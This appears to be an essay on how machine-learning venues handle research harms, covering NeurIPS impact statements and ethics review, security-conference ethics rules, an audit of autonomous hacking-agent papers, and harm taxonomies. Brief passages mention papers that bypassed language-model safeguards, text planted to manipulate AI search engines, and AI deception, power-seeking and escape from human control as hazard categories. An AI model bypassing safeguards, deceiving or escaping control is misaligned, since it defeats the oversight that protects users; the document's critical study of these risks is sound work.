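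The survey is too small and too self-selected to support precise conclusions. Even in a random sample of 37 submitters, a figure of 43% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. These submitters chose to respond, and people who answer a questionnaire about a new rule probably feel more strongly about it than those who ignore it. The time estimates also rely on memory. Still, the low time estimates are believable, because respondents had little reason to understate their effort to strangers and two hours is plenty of time to write 169 words.

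Abuhamad and Rheault also noticed that most respondents who spent less than an hour on the statement had their papers accepted, while those who sought outside help seemed to have fewer rejections. They rightly warn against reading much into this. Careful teams may both seek outside advice and write better papers.

### Why the separate section ended

For 2021, new programme chairs replaced the compulsory section with a checklist covering several kinds of responsible research. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) called the previous year's changes "a huge step forward". They drew on the conference's author survey, discussion at a workshop on broader impacts, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the field, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it.

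The chairs also wanted authors to think about consequences while writing the paper. Authors are more likely to leave a section until just before the deadline if it comes at the end. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the British research funder UKRI had dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" document for a similar reason: it wanted applicants to treat impact as part of the project.

From 2021, authors could discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) describes the discussion as encouraged but no longer required, and as restricted to negative impacts. That restriction made sense, since authors had written readily about the benefits. The discussion now counted toward the page limit, however, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts,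 but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

Ashurst and colleagues mention a backlash on social media and think negative attitudes among authors may have contributed to the change. They also point out that the change made the policy harder to study. Once authors could put the discussion anywhere, researchers could no longer collect it simply by extracting one labelled section, so it became harder to tell whether authors were improving.

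### Ritual or a fair first attempt?

Even before any impact statements were written, critics complained that they would become a ritual. When NeurIPS announced the rule, the Toronto researcher Roger Grosse predicted that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", VentureBeat reported. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, disagreed. She thought that AI research reaches the market so quickly that researchers have to consider how people will use it, and that leaving this to ethics specialists misunderstands a researcher's responsibility. She attributed much of the alarm to computer scientists' training, which had not taught them a vocabulary for the subject.

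The 2020 results give Grosse a good deal of support. Many authors wrote a short paragraph in about an hour, for reviewers who they believed would ignore it, and often used familiar wording. But some authors investigated the harms at length, and 16% of the survey's respondents sought outside support. Nobody has measured what share of the statements were empty, and "ritual" describes the authors' motives, which readers can only guess from the text.

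Ashurst and colleagues reply that one year, with little warning or guidance, could not show the method's potential. Good practice and good examples take time to develop. The NeurIPS communications chair had also said, in February 2020, that norms for the statements would form over several conferences. The confusion in the statements supports the reply too. Some authors discussed only benefits, as they might in a grant application. One team considered only effects within about six months, and another wrote about reproducibility. Authors who misunderstood the task might have done better after seeing good examples.

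This is a good reason not to declare the method useless, but it is not evidence that the method works. Time would probably have cleared up the confusion, but it would not have given authors a reason to reveal an awkward danger, because the promise not to reject papers over their statements left reviewers with little power to reward or punish what authors wrote. More examples could even have made matters worse. One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", since authors could look to earlier papers for inspiration. Prunkl and colleagues recognise the same difficulty with official guidance, where too little produces poor statements and too much produces boilerplate.

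Practice at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, gives some reason for doubt. ICML introduced its own compulsory impact statement a few years later and, according to Hullman, offered ready-made text for authors with little to add. The text says that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML did warn authors to think before using it, because the statement would be visible if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. But careless authors have reason to worry only if a reviewer notices the danger they left out.

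Hullman suggests that authors instead discuss harms in their review of related work, citing critical research by people who study those harms. Authors already know how to write such a review, and they know that reviewers may object if they miss an important source. Many also write it early, when they could still change direction, although she doubts that they often would. She thinks this approach would suit authors who lack the training and the incentive to write about harms themselves.

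A commenter on her post objected that compulsory citations would be worse than empty paragraphs. Authors rushing to meet a deadline would copy whichever critical paper everyone else cited, even if it was wrong, and other researchers would compete to write that paper. New work might have no relevant criticism to cite. The objection is strongest for new capabilities, where a risk analysis matters most. The hypothetical team could cite earlier research on automated hacking, but only the team would know that its agent finds a flaw for a few dollars.

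To settle the larger dispute, the same commenter proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and checking a year later whether their effects on society were any worse. This would provide a control group, which was missing in 2020. The outcome would be very hard to measure, though, because most papers harm nobody and the harm from the rest may take years to appear. A more practical trial could compare how the two groups of authors release their work, such as whether they hold back dangerous code or warn the people at risk before publishing.

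## Checklists and ethics reviewers at conferences and journals

In 2020, most researchers who wrote NeurIPS impact statements had little reason to expect a response. From 2021, the conference asked authors to write less and recruited more people to check their papers for potential harms. An outside reader can notice a danger that the authors missed or left out, and can ask for changes they would rather not make. But this only helps if someone sends the paper to that reader and the reader has some influence over what happens next.

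### The NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Jessica Hullman recounts that authors in 2023 were asked, where appropriate, "did you discuss potential negative societal impacts of your work?" and answered yes, no or not applicable. The checklist is compulsory in 2026, according to the NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers.

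When the discussion became optional in 2021, most authors dropped it. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. About 90% of accepted papers had attempted a statement the year before. Some of the drop is harmless, because researchers with very abstract papers no longer had to find something to say. But theory and optimization, the subjects with the highest opt-out rates in 2020, made up only a sixth of the 2021 papers, so they can't explain most of the drop. Many authors probably wrote about harm in 2020 only because it was required.

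The code of ethics behind the checklist covers risky releases in more detail. NeurIPS tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with "necessary safeguards", such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

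Asking users of the hypothetical flaw-finding agent to agree to a code of conduct would match the conference's example of a safeguard, but a criminal could agree and then misuse the agent. The code of ethics also asks authors who release their work to provide the software, model weights and settings that outsiders need to examine it. The four researchers could therefore cite the code of ethics to support either restricting the agent or releasing everything.

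### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review usually begins when a technical reviewer, or an area chair supervising several papers, flags a submission. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year NeurIPS ran ethics review on a large scale. The chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper. They included even papers likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because they wanted the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive".

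In most cases, the ethics reviewers only gave advice. They usually asked for a fuller discussion of some problem, and occasionally for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing data and code. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make specific changes, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. These nine were 3% of the flagged papers and about one in a thousand submissions.

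Conditional acceptance is rare, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is the only outcome in which someone checks that the authors did what the ethics reviewers asked. Otherwise, authors can promise a change during the discussion and then forget to make it.

In 2026, ethics reviewers still only advise. Each reads up to five papers during the two-week main review period and recommends ways to reduce harm. According to NeurIPS (2026), when the conference has rejected a paper for gross violations of its code of ethics, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit. The conference can also investigate a paper after publication and revoke its status, though this would not recover code that people had already downloaded.

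The number of flagged papers has grown faster than the conference.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Share flagged | Outcomes in the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditions for four dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | Flags only |
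| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | Flags only |

NeurIPS (2023) reports how many papers were flagged in 2022 and 2023, in counts it calls preliminary, and NeurIPS (2024) reports the most recent count. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 2025, up from 377 in 2024, but does not report how many papers were flagged.

Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report the four dataset papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. Their count of all flagged papers, 500, is slightly higher than the later one. They confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 flagged submissions to the conference's datasets and benchmarks track, and classed 25 of those as serious and four as severe. The track's chairs made the final decisions. For 2023 and 2024, outsiders can see that reviewers raised more concerns, but not whether those concerns changed more papers.

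NeurIPS does reject papers to enforce other rules. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 11 cases that year in which the chairs overturned a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. That is more papers than the main track rejected or accepted conditionally on ethical grounds in 2021. Negligent reviewing is much easier to establish than future harm, which may explain the difference.

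NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, had similar results when it introduced ethics review in 2021. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, report that reviewers and area chairs flagged about 150 papers. The programme chairs accepted seven on conditions and later rejected one of them. For most of the seven, the conditions included clarifying how the researchers had handled human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Such conditions protect a study's participants but have little effect on how others later use its results.

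The NeurIPS process may have had some influence beyond the conference. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews of projects and cited the conference's process as one reason. But this is the organisers' account of their own programme, and all three institutions may have had other reasons.

### Which papers reach an ethics reviewer

Technical reviewers rarely flag the same papers for ethics review. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 submissions to test how consistent its decisions were. Reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but flagged both copies of only three papers. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such match, so the flags weren't random, but a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other. Whether the paper on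 the flaw-finding agent reached an ethics reviewer would therefore depend heavily on who its technical reviewers were.

Many flags were mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked how the authors presented the results. Others reported plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. The following year, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without giving a category of concern. The ethics chairs read all 115 and found no apparent ethical problem in 103.

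Reviewers also failed to flag some papers that raised ethical concerns. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched submissions for keywords and found work on surveillance and on generating faces and voices, along with papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The chairs recommended running such searches systematically in future. A search takes little effort and doesn't rely on a busy reviewer's attention, but it finds only the kinds of paper that have caused trouble before, so it may miss a paper on a new capability.

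The 2023 chairs interpreted that year's lower flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Most of the drop came from the datasets track, where the rate fell from 25% to 11% while submissions more than doubled. Authors may have become more careful, or the additional papers may have used less sensitive data. In 2024 the overall rate rose to its highest level yet. The flag rate depends on both the papers and the reviewers, so a change in it doesn't by itself show whether either has improved.

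Reviewers marked "inappropriate potential applications and impact" as a concern in about a fifth of flagged papers in both 2021 (52 of 265) and 2023 (76 of 395 in the main track). The other categories included biased data, privacy, copyright and poor evaluation.

The expertise of the 2021 ethics reviewers didn't match this workload very well. Ninety-two of the 105 knew about discrimination and fairness, which reviewers had raised in 34 papers. Only 34 of the 105 knew about privacy and security, which reviewers had raised in 51 papers. A fairness specialist could read the flaw-finding paper carefully and still not know whether the maintainers of small libraries could write patches in time.

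Two ethics reviewers reading the same paper often disagreed. In 2021, both thought there was no ethical issue in about 35% of such papers, and only one thought so in about 26%. They also disagreed in about 35% of cases over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem. This much disagreement is a practical reason not to give each reviewer a veto.

### What authors and ethics reviewers noticed

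Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 discussions of societal impact from 2021 and all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the public reviews probably leave out some of the most serious disagreements.

In the 231 discussions, researchers tended to locate the danger outside their own work. They wrote about malicious users in 14% of the discussions, usually people making fake videos and fake news or conducting surveillance. In 18%, they warned against using the method in settings it was not designed for. They often left it to practitioners to take care, attributed the problem to their whole subfield, or recommended future research. Only 26 discussions proposed a way to reduce harm, and only five described one that the researchers had already carried out.

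Ethics reviewers paid more attention to choices the authors had made themselves. They asked where data came from, whether an ethics board had approved a study, and whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. One reviewer objected to a dataset of 80 million small images that its creators had retracted. The authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Another reviewer recommended removing experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

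Some ethics reviewers also described misuse more precisely than authors typically did. One paper presented a method for identifying individuals from a few of their decisions. Its ethics reviewer pointed out that marketers and the police would want to use the method, and explained how it could violate privacy. Another reviewer suggested that racists could use voice-conversion software to harass people. Readers could act on these warnings more easily than on a general remark about bad actors.

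This contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often ethics reviewers caught something that a paper's own authors had missed. Liu and colleagues took the author statements from a random sample of papers and the ethics reviews from papers that someone had already flagged, so the two groups of papers may have had different problems. They did compare technical reviewers with ethics reviewers, and in 90% of the reviews the two raised at least some of the same issues. This was a generous count, because it included as a match every case where the technical reviewer had flagged a paper without giving a reason.

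Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews and removing it in six. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in about half the reviews and to take steps to reduce harm in 27%, though some of the requests for steps were for a longer discussion of possible protections. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. An extra paragraph is easy to agree to, however, so we can't infer how they would have reacted to a request to withhold code.

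Reviewers were sometimes lenient about dangers that a paper shared with its whole subfield. One accepted that people could misuse a paper's technique for generating images, but saw this as no reason to reject the paper because the danger was not specific to that technique. This is fair to any one paper, but if every reviewer reasons this way, a series of small improvements can produce a dangerous capability without anyone having judged the whole series. For a similar reason, Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to assess families of methods.

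### Giving reviewers something to check

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 struggled to judge whether authors had thought about a problem without reading the whole paper, even though the checklist showed them where to look. ICML requires an impact statement in a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit, which makes the discussion easier to find. But if authors use ICML's stock sentence, which says that no consequence needs highlighting, the reviewer has to work out the consequences alone before deciding whether the authors were right to leave them out.

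Jessica Hullman's proposal to discuss harms alongside related work would help with this, because a reviewer could name a missing source for the authors to read and respond to. That would be more productive than arguing about whether the authors had imagined enough harms.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft of Hullman's post, pointed out that impact statements assume authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone uses their work. Hullman agreed that authors know the details better than most critics, but she thought it contradictory to say that consequences require careful reflection and then expect people who have never considered them to describe them well.

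The hypothetical paper is an example of how the work could be divided. Only the four researchers can report what the agent costs to run and where it fails. They could cite studies of the burden on volunteers who maintain small libraries, and a reviewer could check whether they had chosen the right ones. Other people would still need to judge whether the new measurements made that burden much worse.

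### Stricter rules at security conferences

The main computer-security conferences go further than NeurIPS in specifying what authors must analyse. Most refer to the Menlo Report, a 2012 US Department of Homeland Security document on the ethics of information technology research. It asks researchers to respect people, weigh benefits and harms, treat groups fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. Happe and Cito compared the conferences' 2026 rules for applying these principles. In the table, "conditional" means that a rule applies only in some circumstances or that the conference encourages the step without requiring it.

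| What the authors provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
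| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | No rule | Conditional | No rule |
| Account of ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities to those responsible | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

USENIX has the strictest requirements of the four conferences. CCS refers authors to them for details, but only if their paper raises ethical questions. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section but specifies less of what it must contain. NDSS has fewer rules about format, but it requires authors to address the consequences of both conducting the research and publishing it.

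None of the four venues requires every author to discuss misuse. USENIX and CCS require it under certain conditions, which an agent that breaks into computers would clearly meet, so the four researchers would have to discuss misuse at both. At IEEE S&P they would have to write an ethics section, but the specific rules would allow them to say little about criminals.

All four conferences can reject a paper for failing to comply. So can two others that Happe and Cito examined, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, but the threat of rejection is much less useful there because authors get only a sentence or two about what an ethics statement should contain.

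The compulsory sections at USENIX and IEEE S&P also avoid some of the problems with flags, because every paper includes an analysis that reviewers can question. Reviewers still have to notice what is missing, but they have a better chance of doing so with an explicit list of affected people than with a ticked box or no statement at all.

### A baseline for the new rules

Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents shows how far the field was from these standards. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit mainly shows how researchers behaved without them and can't be used to judge whether the rules work.

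Few of the 54 papers would have fully met the new requirements. Only 37% had a separate ethics section. Just over half named at least two groups with an interest in the work, and 17 counted attackers as one such group. While 44% discussed both benefits and harms, only four papers explicitly weighed them and stated a decision about whether to go ahead. Only two considered that better AI models could later make their agent more dangerous.

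The researchers also had a narrow idea of whom to warn. The one team that found a previously unknown vulnerability reported it to the vendor. Nine papers described bypassing a language model's safeguards, but none mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to treat such bypasses as a normal by-product of the work. They want model providers to get the same warning and time to prepare as software vendors.

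Authors who mentioned misuse were no more likely to keep their agents private. They released code or offensive prompts in 19 of 31 papers, compared with eight of the 23 papers that did not mention misuse. The audit covers only what authors wrote, so some may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

The audit found no statistically significant link between recognising the danger of misuse and taking concrete countermeasures (p = 0.12), but this result is fragile because only eight papers reported a concrete countermeasure. Seven of them recognised the danger. If the eighth had also done so, the p-value would have been about 0.02, which researchers usually regard as significant. The audit is too small to establish a link or rule one out.

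Before the new rules, peer review had not obviously led to more discussion of ethics. Happe and Cito compared 35 peer-reviewed papers with 19 that they had found only as preprints. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the effect of peer review, because some of the preprints may have been under review and the published papers came from many venues.

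Happe and Cito expect the gap between recognising a danger and reducing it to persist under the 2026 rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing affected people and possible harms. Testing an agent on isolated machines usually doesn't trigger ethics-board review, and a team whose agent automates familiar attacks has no new vulnerability to report. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask specifically about the conditions for releasing code and about advice to defenders.

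Another audit could test their prediction once enough papers have gone through the new process. It would have to compare conferences with strict rules to those with vague ones over the same period, because hacking agents are improving and authors may become more cautious without being told to. If the strict rules work, concrete countermeasures should increase more at USENIX than at AsiaCCS.

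## Harm taxonomies published beside a model

Most conferences leave authors to decide which harms to write about. A harm taxonomy lists kinds of harm, usually with an explanation of how each one arises. It can remind authors of harms outside their own field, and it makes papers easier to compare. Authors can also use it to record which harms they considered and set aside.

Ordinary prose rarely records which harms the authors considered and dismissed. Under the NeurIPS checklist guidance, which *Express Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces, authors should consider harms from correct use, wrong results and misuse, but they needn't mention, for example, that a generic training algorithm could help people build deepfake generators faster. This keeps papers short, but readers can't tell whether the authors dismissed an unmentioned danger or overlooked it, which one line in a table would show.

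### The risk section of the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), discusses misuse, bias and energy use at length, and shows how good a free-form discussion of harms can be. The researchers monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. They found a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2 came out in 2019, but few experiments and no successful deployments. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who reported no discernible change in how well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones, operated. The researchers then considered what would make misuse worthwhile. A disinformation bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its posts, which limits how far the operation can grow.

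"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a test of gender bias in which GPT-3 continued openings such as "The detective was a". For 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one.

This is far more informative than most NeurIPS statements from the same year. But the researchers wrote that the impacts of such models were "numerous" and discussed only a few, without listing the rest. They did not discuss models that repeat personal data from their training text or give bad medical advice to well-meaning users, and both problems soon appeared in practice.

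Other teams may copy a good risk section and repeat its omissions. The paper on the Korean language model HyperCLOVA, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), has an impact statement with headings for misuse, bias and energy. The heading on bias, "Fairness, Bias, and Representation", is the same as in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, though the HyperCLOVA statement does also mention private information.

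### DeepMind's release of 8 December 2021

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published three papers about language models on the same day. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) described Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and beat earlier language models on 100 of 124 tasks. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. The third paper introduced RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large text database as it writes.

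| Risk area | Number of risks | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | Worse performance for some social groups |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals private or dangerous facts that its training text contains or implies | Leaks of private information |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | The model produces false statements because they are likely sequences of words | Bad medical or legal advice |
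| Malicious uses | 4 | People use the model to do harm | Fraud and impersonation |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | People converse with the model and trust it too much | Unsafe reliance on its answers |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Worse jobs |

The three subjects in OpenAI's GPT-3 section fall under discrimination, malicious uses and environmental harms in DeepMind's taxonomy. The taxonomy also covers information hazards, accidental misinformation and the effects of conversing with a model, none of which the GPT-3 section discusses. DeepMind's researchers identified the risks through internal workshops and wide reading, but left work with outside partners and affected communities for later.

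### What one entry contains

Each 2021 entry begins with an invented exchange between a person and a model, followed by a label, a description of the problem and some examples. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), uses a tighter format, giving a causal mechanism, evidence and mitigation for each risk already observed.

The entry on privacy leaks, for example, describes how a model can memorise personal details in its training text and repeat them to strangers. The victim may not have been careless, because other people may have posted the information. As evidence, the entry cites researchers who obtained phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 without malicious prompting. It also cites a report that Copilot, a coding assistant, had revealed working API keys, which are passwords that programs use.

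The suggested mitigation is differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. Weidinger and colleagues add that nobody had established whether it was suitable for training a large model from scratch on web text. *Scaling Language Models* reports that researchers had used such methods to train a model with 340 million parameters and to adjust models with up to 1.5 billion. Gopher was more than 180 times larger than the largest of these.

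A reader can challenge each part of this entry separately. For example, an engineer might accept the evidence but know of a better remedy.

The labels "anticipated" and "observed" depend partly on judgment. The 2021 version listed cheaper disinformation as an anticipated risk, and the 2022 version listed it as observed. The later version cites a study in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind, and a student whose GPT-3 blog post attracted international attention. Neither was a real disinformation campaign, and the 2021 version had already cited both. The label seems to have changed mainly because the researchers came to read the same evidence differently.

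### What the taxonomy changed

Gopher's model card, a standard form that describes a model and its intended uses, gives the model's date as December 2020. Weidinger and colleagues began work on their taxonomy in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021. The completed taxonomy therefore came too late to shape Gopher's training, though it could still have influenced the release.

DeepMind did restrict the release. The model card names the company's own researchers as the intended users and states, without giving a reason, "We will not make this model available publicly." The decision fits the advice of Weidinger and colleagues, who recommend limiting and monitoring access as the main defence against disinformation, but it also fits a company with no product to sell. *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), an article in Fortune,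 quotes DeepMind's vice president of research as saying that commercialising Gopher was "not the focus right now". The public evidence doesn't show that DeepMind would have released the model without the taxonomy.

The taxonomy also had little visible effect on testing. The Gopher team tested for abusive language, bias and performance on different dialects, all of which belong to the discrimination area. They found that larger models responded to abusive prompts with more abusive text, up to a point, and that greater size didn't close the performance gap between dialects. They said they had chosen measures already common in the field. For risks more generally, the model card refers readers to the taxonomy, so the team could acknowledge many dangers without measuring them. Part of the reason was a lack of tools. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) said in the announcement, *Language modelling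 at scale*, that existing benchmarks could not assess some important risks, such as people believing a model's false statements.

The standard forms brought out some useful admissions. The model card records that the team considered removing toxic text from the training data and decided against it because filtering can introduce new biases. A similar form for the dataset gives the answer "No" to a question about whether anyone conducted an ethical review, a detail that a team writing free prose would probably have left out.

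The 21 risks DeepMind analysed come from operating a language model, but the company released a paper, not the model. The paper showed which abilities improve with size and advised other groups on how to avoid some training problems. That could help another laboratory build a similar model sooner, which is not one of the 21 risks.

RETRO looks more like a response to the taxonomy. Rae and colleagues presented it as building on the taxonomy because it reduced the energy needed for training and made the model's output easier to trace to a source. But a laboratory would want cheaper training even without the taxonomy.

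People outside DeepMind have used the categories to compile lists of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from many documents, took the 2022 version as its starting framework because it was among the most cited in the repository's review and its areas appeared in many other taxonomies. This shows influence on how people classify risks, but not on which tests developers run or what they release.

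### Answering critics or disarming them

By 2021, some linguists and AI researchers had called on companies to stop building very large language models, citing bias and energy use. Kahn wrote that DeepMind "tried to inoculate itself against this criticism" by publishing the taxonomy alongside Gopher. Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told him that the research could bring benefits "if done in a responsible way".

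In their taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues discuss the critics' evidence on bias seriously and at length. They do not answer the critics' call to stop, because that would require weighing harms against benefits, which they deliberately left out. They also excluded harms from training and mentioned its environmental cost only briefly, although energy use was one of the main complaints.

Outsiders can't check the motive that "inoculate" implies, but a purely defensive document would probably have been less critical of the company's own model. The 2022 version uses Gopher's stereotypes about occupations as evidence of harm, and quotes the Gopher team's finding that it was "straightforward" to make the model produce toxic statements. The taxonomy gave critics better material but didn't address their main demand.

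### The x-risk sheet

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a questionnaire about existential risks, or x-risks, which they define as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They designed it for AI safety papers, whose authors already claim to be reducing some danger. Seven of its 15 questions require a written answer, and the other eight are boxes to tick.

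The first four questions are about benefits. Authors explain how their work should reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which background factors it improves, such as a laboratory's safety culture. They then describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The next four are boxes that identify reasons the work might not matter:

- The results are fragile or untested on leading models.
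- No practical system could ever do the task much better than people.
- The method depends on human reliability.
- The method conflicts with general capabilities or profit, so competitors would be tempted to drop it.

The second part covers whether the work also makes AI more powerful in general. Authors explain why it improves safety more than capabilities and, in question 10, describe a way it could hasten capabilities or existential risks. Four more boxes cover progress on ordinary capability tasks, help with general goals such as planning or efficiency, skills associated with general intelligence in people, and safety gains that come from making AI more capable. Authors can add doubts and clarifications under the last question.

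Question 10 is the most valuable because it makes authors give the case against their own work. One completed sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. In it, the team acknowledges speeding up a popular software library to run the experiments, which also helps capability research. The team left the efficiency box unticked on the grounds that the change was minor. Because the sheet discloses both the speedup and this reasoning, readers can judge the decision for themselves.

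The sheet would be less useful to the four researchers with the flaw-finding agent. They could present the agent as a tool for cyber-defence, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as safety research, and question 10 would prompt them to mention break-ins. But the sheet has no questions about whether to release the code or whom to warn.

The clearest examples of the sheet in use are five that its creators, Hendrycks and Mazeika, provided for earlier papers, at least two of which they had co-written. Those papers were already public, so the sheets could not have changed how anyone did the research or released it. The organisers of a 2022 workshop offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, according to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. The awards encouraged the same kind of analysis, but they also gave entrants a reason to overstate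 weak connections.

### A worked risk table

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) offers a simpler format. Each card records a kind of harm, who could suffer it, and what has to happen first. The table below adapts this format to Outlier Exposure, a harmless method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and a colleague published in 2019. The method trains a detector on varied examples of unusual data, which makes it better at spotting kinds it has never seen. The rows on surveillance and AI progress follow the completed x-risk sheet for the method, and the other three are illustrative.

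| Possible harm | Who could suffer | What has to happen first | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repressive government uses the detector for surveillance | People whose behaviour looks unusual | The government has data on them and can act on it | Accept, because the benefits are larger |
| The detector misses a new kind of fault | People who depend on the monitored system | Operators drop their other checks | Reduce, by telling operators to keep a second check |
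| The detector flags a minority's ordinary behaviour | Members of that minority | The examples of normal data leave them out | Reduce, by reporting error rates for each group |
| The method speeds up AI progress | Potentially everyone | Researchers use it to choose what powerful models learn from | Set aside, because there has been little such crossover |
| The detector leaks private records | People in the training data | Someone extracts records from it | Set aside, because it produces a score and not text |

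The last row shows why a taxonomy should list even the harms it dismisses. A privacy specialist could object that scores sometimes reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and the authors could then test for that. If they had instead written a paragraph that never mentioned privacy, the specialist would have had no reasoning to correct.

The table makes it easy to see that the decision on surveillance rests on an opinion ("the benefits are larger"), while the decision on AI progress rests on a claim that someone could check. Putting a weak reason in a table doesn't make it stronger, and the people under surveillance might not agree that the benefits are larger.

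### Vague answers, old lists and missing ranks

Authors can be as vague when filling in a broad category as when writing a paragraph. The 2021 taxonomy includes help with writing code for cyberattacks, and the four researchers could mention attackers beside it without giving details and count the risk as covered. Asking for a condition and a decision, as in the worked table, makes such a remark look incomplete, though a determined author could still be vague in every column.

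Lists also become outdated quickly. In June 2022, Weidinger and colleagues still classed help with cyberattacks as an anticipated risk. By 2026, there were enough papers on hacking agents for Happe and Cito's audit. Such agents take actions themselves, whereas the 2021 list mostly concerns text that a person then reads or uses. The list also has no category for attacks on the model's sources, such as public posts written to manipulate AI search engines. People who write these posts plant text for somebody else's model to find, so they fall outside the taxonomy's definition of malicious use, which covers people who use the model to do harm.

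Weidinger and colleagues left other gaps deliberately, excluding superintelligence, abilities they expected to be several years away, and models that combine language with images or robotics. Within months, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception and power-seeking among the speculative hazards of advanced AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) then divided these risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, meaning systems that escape human control. Only malicious use is also an area in the 2021 taxonomy. Races and organisational failures are about how laboratories behave, so a list of what can go wrong with a model has no place for its developer to report that it cut corners to beat a rival.

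Even a complete list wouldn't tell authors which harm to deal with first. The 21 risks have no order of importance, and the labels "observed" and "anticipated" describe the evidence for a risk, not its severity. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a formula for thinking about severity:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

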